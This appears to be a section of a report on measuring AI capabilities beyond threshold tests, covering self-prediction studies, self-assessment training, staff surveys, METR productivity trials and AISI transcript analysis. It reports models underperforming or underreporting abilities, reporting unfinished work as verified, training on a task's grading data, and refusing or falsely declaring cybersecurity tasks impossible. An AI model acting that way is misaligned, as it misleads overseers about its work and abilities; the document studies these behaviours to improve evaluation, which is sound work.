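Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behavior in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They ran a model several times each on an original prompt and an edited version, and recorded whether its most common answer changed. They then showed the model both prompts and asked whether the edit would change its answer. In other tasks, the model had to predict its accuracy, choose the edit most likely to change its answer, or write such an edit itself.

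A model can score well on these questions without any self-knowledge. If edits change its answer only 5% of the time, it can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore report a *skill score*, which measures how much a model improves on a simple rule that ignores the particular example. Current models showed some skill but scored far below the maximum, and the strongest models did not always score highest.

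In one example, adding a short misleading statement to a mathematics problem changed two models' answers from 623 to 622, which is wrong. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, though both had predicted that their answer would not change. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its program would call at least one of a list of built-in functions, but the program did so in one of five samples. Five samples give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but a rate of 92% would almost never produce that result.

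Most of these tasks measure whether an answer changes, not whether it improves. The task in which a model writes its own edit is the closest to something testers could use. After a failure, a tester could ask the model how to change the instructions, make that change, and run the task again. If the suggestion worked, the tester could verify the success without trusting the model's report. If it didn't, the tester would have done only one extra run.

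### Training models to assess themselves

Developers can train models to report their own abilities more accurately, but the training can damage those abilities. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models to decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger model. To find out which questions a model could solve, they first ran it five times on each one. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one answer was correct, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

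They compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy a correct decision, sometimes with an explanation. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own reasoning and receives a reward if its decision is right. The table gives the results for mathematics as *macro F1*. Each of the two possible decisions gets a score that combines how often the model is right when it makes that decision with how many of the questions that call for that decision it identifies. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores, with a maximum of 1.

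| Model | Before training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Gains in science were smaller, with final scores between 0.57 and 0.69. Reinforcement learning barely changed the models' average success at solving problems, but fine-tuning on bare decisions reduced their performance to an average of 34% of its original level in mathematics and 20% in science.

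A model can choose to solve about the right share of questions and still misjudge which ones it can solve. One fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions were correct. It would have done slightly better by choosing to solve every question. After reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its decisions were correct.

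This training can't by itself reveal abilities that the tests miss, because it uses the test results as the correct answers. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 90% chance of failing all five attempts. The training would then reward it for reporting that it can't solve the problem. Broken graders and small budgets would have the same effect. Developers who want reports about rare or partial ability would have to train on results from more attempts, scored more finely and run under better conditions.

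### Self-report as a screen

A tester could use a model's self-reports to decide which skills to test further, as doctors use a cheap screening test to decide which patients need a more expensive examination. The value of this screening depends on two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of the skills the model has that it reports having, and *specificity* is the share of the skills it lacks that it reports lacking.

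Suppose that a test has recorded 1,000 skills as absent, but that the model actually has 100 of them. If its reports have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, the result is:

| | Model has the skill | Model lacks the skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports "yes" | 80 | 360 | 440 |
| Reports "no" | 20 | 540 | 560 |

A "yes" is right 18% of the time (80 of 440) and a "no" 96% of the time (540 of 560), though a tester who assumed that every skill was absent would already be right 90% of the time. Without the reports, the tester would have to retest all 1,000 skills to find the 100 missed ones, or ten for each one found. Retesting only the 440 skills that got a "yes" would find 80, or one for every 5.5 retests. This saves more than half of the work but loses a fifth of the missed skills.

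The results depend strongly on how many skills the test missed in the first place.

| Share of skills present but missed | A "yes" is right | A "no" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 99% |
| 10% | 18% | 96% |
| 30% | 46% | 88% |
| 50% | 67% | 75% |

A cautious model's "yes" reports could be equally accurate but much less useful. With a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 90%, a "yes" is again right 18% of the time, but the reports identify only 20 of the 100 missed skills. Reports from the model in the multiplication experiment would have been no more useful than these.

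The assumed sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60% are probably optimistic. A yes/no report with those rates has an AUROC of 0.70, while in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the estimates models made before attempting a task had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64. If the AUROC is 0.64 and the estimates for both kinds of task follow normal distributions with the same spread, keeping the sensitivity at 80% lowers the specificity to about 37%. A "yes" would then be right only 12% of the time, and the tester would retest about 650 skills to find 80. Even 0.64 may be too high here, because it comes from ordinary tasks. Skills on which the model has already failed are a narrower group and probably harder to rank.

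Asking several models would not necessarily help. In 87% of cases, the three models in that study agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Using reports to choose the next test

Even a weak ranking is useful when a tester can run only a few extra tests. With an AUROC of 0.64 and the same assumptions, the 100 skills with the highest estimates would include about 20 that the first test missed, compared with 10 in a random 100. Overconfidence does not matter here because the tester uses only the order of the estimates. Concrete questions about easier versions of a task are likely to work better than general questions. For example, after a model fails to repair a large program, the tester could ask whether it could find the faulty file, explain the error or fix a single function, and then test it on the tasks it rates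 itself best at.

A model's report of its own abilities cannot replace a test. A "yes" that is wrong four times in five is not evidence that the model can do a job. A tester who trusts every "no" in the example overlooks 20 skills, any of which might be dangerous, so a "no" is not a sound basis for leaving out a safeguard. Models may also underreport dangerous abilities. Blandfort and Pawar found that, on evaluations of harmful behaviour, models reported rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Nobody has shown that this bias extends to abilities, but a model that deliberately underperforms on a test could also deny the ability when asked.

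None of these studies used self-reports to recover skills that a threshold test had missed. Most count a report as wrong if it disagrees with the test result, so if a model correctly reported a skill that a faulty grader had rejected, they would record the report as overconfidence. The informal multiplication experiment did recover a missed skill, but it did so through a better prompt, and the model's reports were misleading.

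A direct study would take tasks that a model had failed under ordinary conditions and ask the model which of them, or which parts, it could do. The researchers would then retest the model with more attempts, a larger budget and graders that had been checked for errors. They would also need to retest a random sample of what the model said it could not do, to estimate how many skills its reports had missed.

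## Staff reports, user reports and transcripts

Testers can learn about a model's abilities by asking the people who work with it or by reading the *transcript*, the log of what the model wrote and did during an attempt. They do not have to rely on the model's own account.

### What users notice

An employee at Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview for a tutorial on adapting software optimisations from one type of chip to another. According to Anthropic's report on the model, the employee caught four errors over 38 turns, and the model fixed each one only after the employee questioned it. A grader who marked the first draft would have recorded a failure, whereas the full conversation showed that the model could write a long tutorial and correct its mistakes once someone pointed them out, but did not reliably find them itself.

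Users can also recognise useful work in a failed task. An outside partner gave the same model an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights. The model found four of them but did not complete the task, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The researchers who wrote the problem read the model's work and judged the model much more useful for real research than its predecessors.

Users sometimes report work that no tester thought to include in a test. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They said 27% of their work with Claude would not otherwise have happened, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. A benchmark built from people's usual work would leave such tasks out.

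Users differ in how many of a model's errors they notice. In biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A novice can therefore mistake a draft for nearly finished work when an expert would see a flawed first attempt. Users also can't report on output they haven't read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

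### What Anthropic asked its staff

Several of Anthropic's reports on new models include small staff surveys about AI research. The company asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and how much it sped up people's work.

| Model | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | How much does it raise your productivity, and could it fully automate an entry-level job? | 9 estimated a gain of 100% or more; none saw full automation |
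| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools? | Anthropic concluded that it could not easily do so |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | Is it a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher or engineer, now or after three months of work on its scaffold? | 1 said it already was; 4 gave it a 50% chance after three months |
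| Claude Mythos Preview | about 130 | How much does it raise your productivity, compared with having no AI? | About fourfold on average |

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who objected to Anthropic's heavy reliance on the Opus 4.6 survey. He argued that only 11 of the 16 people had given a strong signal at first, and that colleagues are open to groupthink and social pressure. Anthropic later wrote that the estimates of that model had gone down after a "clarifying dialogue" with staff. Such a dialogue can correct a misunderstanding, but if a company questions only the people who rate a model highly, the estimates can only fall.

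For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the 18 answers less weight. It called them consistent with its decision but relied mostly on its staff's daily use of the model, as judged by its Responsible Scaling Officer. It admitted that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult" to make clear to outsiders. For the same decision on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported no survey figures and again relied mainly on daily use. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that the model "remains far from" replacing the company's researchers.

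Anthropic supported its judgement of Mythos 5 with examples from 886 everyday uses. In 41 of these, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it was not. Such examples let outsiders see what kind of supervision the model needs. But Anthropic searched these uses for problems, so the counts leave out any unexpected successes.

A majority opinion is also a poor way to detect a rare ability. If one person in 18 believes that the model can do an entry-level job, that person may be mistaken, or may have found a way of working that the other 17 have not tried. The useful next step is to ask that person for a demonstration. Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, and that in some cases the model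 had carried out an approach that a human had specified. In those cases, staff had mistaken a partial capability, carefully executing someone else's plan, for the ability to do the research independently.

The fourfold productivity figure is harder to use. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that its meaning is unclear. On one reading, AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee worked four times their current hours without it. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly fortyfold. If the pace of progress grows as a power of productivity, that estimate implies that a fourfold gain speeds it up by only about 30%.

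### A trial that compared belief with measured time

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

METR (2026) reports a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

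| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later results point towards a speed-up, but both intervals include no change. METR considers the data unreliable and believes they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The study therefore lost the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made refusals more common. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

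So the 2025 slowdown is no longer a good estimate of how AI affects such developers' speed, and METR thinks they probably worked faster with AI by early 2026. The gap between believed and measured gains still matters, but it does not justify subtracting 40 percentage points from the gains reported in a new survey. It comes from 16 people using older tools, and METR knows of no other study that has compared reported and measured gains in the same group.

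### What the gap means for evidence of ability

The trial measured the speed of a person and a model together, so a slowdown does not show that the model failed. Suppose a task would take a developer 60 minutes alone. With the model, the developer spends 30 minutes explaining the task, the model writes correct code in 5 minutes, and the developer spends 36 minutes checking it. The task then takes 71 minutes, although the model did all the programming. A developer's feeling of working faster also does not show that the model can do any particular part of the work.

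Reports of specific events are more useful than estimates of overall benefit. "It found the faulty function, but I had to rewrite the fix" describes an ability that a tester can check, especially if the user keeps the files, whereas "It makes me twice as productive" does not. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and seven estimated a gain of tenfold or more in the value of their work on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

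The wording of the question also matters. In that survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a display in an hour instead of a day, but the display may add little to the project. METR recommends asking about value and surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased about the gains than the employees.

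Bias can lead respondents to rate AI too high or too low. In an August 2026 poll, 59% of Anthropic staff said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Loyalty to the product could explain some of this difference, but so could greater skill or more suitable tasks. Staff who know that a high rating could delay a release have a reason to give a lower one.

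Outside interviewers can reduce these pressures. In late 2026, Anthropic let METR interview its researchers and examine internal data, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company then redacted much of the report, and a co-founder acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

### Reading an agent's log

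Transcripts don't rely on anyone's memory of what happened. The UK AI Security Institute studied 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. In each task, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Each transcript contains the instructions, the model's commentary, any recorded reasoning, every command the model sent to a tool, and the tool's output. If the model replied without using a tool, the harness prompted it to continue. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens.

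Researchers first read a sample of failed attempts. They then counted messages and tool calls, searched for key phrases, and had another language model label individual messages. They distinguished *hard refusals*, in which a model declines the task outright, from *soft refusals*, in which it tries for a while and then stops engaging. The table lists other common causes of failure.

| What a reader finds in the log | Likely cause | How to check |
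|---|---|---|
| The model declines, perhaps repeatedly | Hard refusal | Change the prompt, or use a version trained to refuse less |
| The model declares the task impossible or asks for help, then stops using tools | Soft refusal or early stop | Tell it to continue |
| Valid commands produce errors unrelated to the task | Broken tool | Repair the tool and run the task again |
| The model is still making progress at the limit | Budget too small | Raise the limit |
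| The tools work, but the model misreads their output or repeats a failed approach | Lack of ability on this attempt | Repeat the task and try easier versions |

One model, which AISI calls B4, refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its 710 attempts. It often typed its refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it used about 60,000 times in total. The effect on its score depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. If B4 refused 30% of attempts at random, it would almost never refuse all ten attempts at the same task, but if it always refused the same 30% of tasks, it would fail every attempt at about 21 of the 71 tasks. In a sample of ten tasks that no model had solved, B4 hardly used its programming tools on seven, so at least some of its failures are weak evidence about its skill.

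Three other models, B1 to B3, used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. On unsolved tasks, 20% to 60% of their messages claimed that the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions. Such claims need checking. Model A1, for example, ended one attempt with a message that it lacked access to essential files. The files might have been missing, or the model might not have looked properly, and a reader can tell which only from the commands and their output.

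Different methods also found different problems. Keyword searches found a usage-policy warning in 31% of the transcripts of B5, one of the newest models, and a standard refusal in 10%. The language-model labels, which covered only a subset of the transcripts, showed almost no refusals by B5. AISI checked these labels only by inspecting examples. Its study shows that the scores were unreliable estimates of ability, but because AISI did not rerun the attempts with the faults removed, it does not show how many more tasks the models could have solved.

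Transcripts can show that a model stops early, but a tester has to change the conditions to find out how much that lowers its score. Claude Opus 4.8 made a small model train about 33 times as fast on average, compared with 51 times for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic learned from the transcripts that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. Anthropic measured the effect of early stopping on another test, in which Claude Opus 5 had up to 300 turns to exploit a flaw in browser software. It reached an average of 9.62 of 16 milestones in a single uninterrupted attempt. When the harness prompted it to continue each time it stopped early, the average rose to 10.14, so early stopping explained only a small part of its shortfall.

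Logs can also expose false successes. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found the data used to grade a forecasting task and trained its forecasting model on that data. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the final scores.

### Cost, bias and partial ability

| Source | Cost | Main biases | Partial ability it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | Low, since staff already use the model | Small groups, social pressure and a stake in the result | Parts of a real job that the model can take over, and the supervision it needs |
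| Reports from outside users | Low to moderate | Keen users are more likely to reply, and their skill varies | Unexpected uses, and work that becomes useful after a correction |
| Transcripts | Low for automatic searches, high for careful reading | Readers and labelling models can misjudge the cause of a failure | Completed steps, near misses, and ability hidden by a refusal, fault or early stop |

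METR paid about 70% of its survey respondents an average of $200 each, or roughly $50,000 in total. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. AISI spent about £30 checking 90 long transcripts for one type of statement, so checking all 6,390 at that rate would cost about £2,100. Careful reading is slower, since a person reading 250 words a minute needs 40 minutes for a 10,000-word transcript, and many of AISI's were longer.

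Transcripts cover only the tasks testers chose to run, but users can report on others. A tester can turn a user's report into a new task, run it several times and read the transcripts of any failures.

### Two runs that both score zero

Suppose an invoicing program gives the wrong total whenever a customer receives a refund. Two models each make one attempt to repair it. An attempt passes only if it passes all eight hidden tests, and both models score zero.

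Model A opens the right file and notes that the program adds refunds instead of subtracting them. It writes a one-line correction, but the harness cannot save the file because the disk is full. The model tries twice more, gets the same error and stops.

Model B opens the same file, and all its tools work. It decides that the tax rate is wrong and changes it. A trial calculation still gives the wrong total for an invoice with a refund. The model changes the tax rate again and reports that the fault is fixed.

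A tester can apply Model A's correction by hand and run the hidden tests. If all eight pass, the correction was right and the model scored zero because the disk was full. The tester should still free some space and repeat the task to estimate the success rate.

Model B's score of zero is better evidence of a lack of ability, because the model kept the same explanation after seeing that its change had not worked. The tester could run the task ten more times without a hint, then repeat it with a hint to look at how the program handles refunds. If Model B always fails without the hint but usually succeeds with it, it can write the repair but has trouble finding the cause. It would then be useful for this job to a programmer who already knows the cause, but not to an owner who knows only that the totals are wrong.
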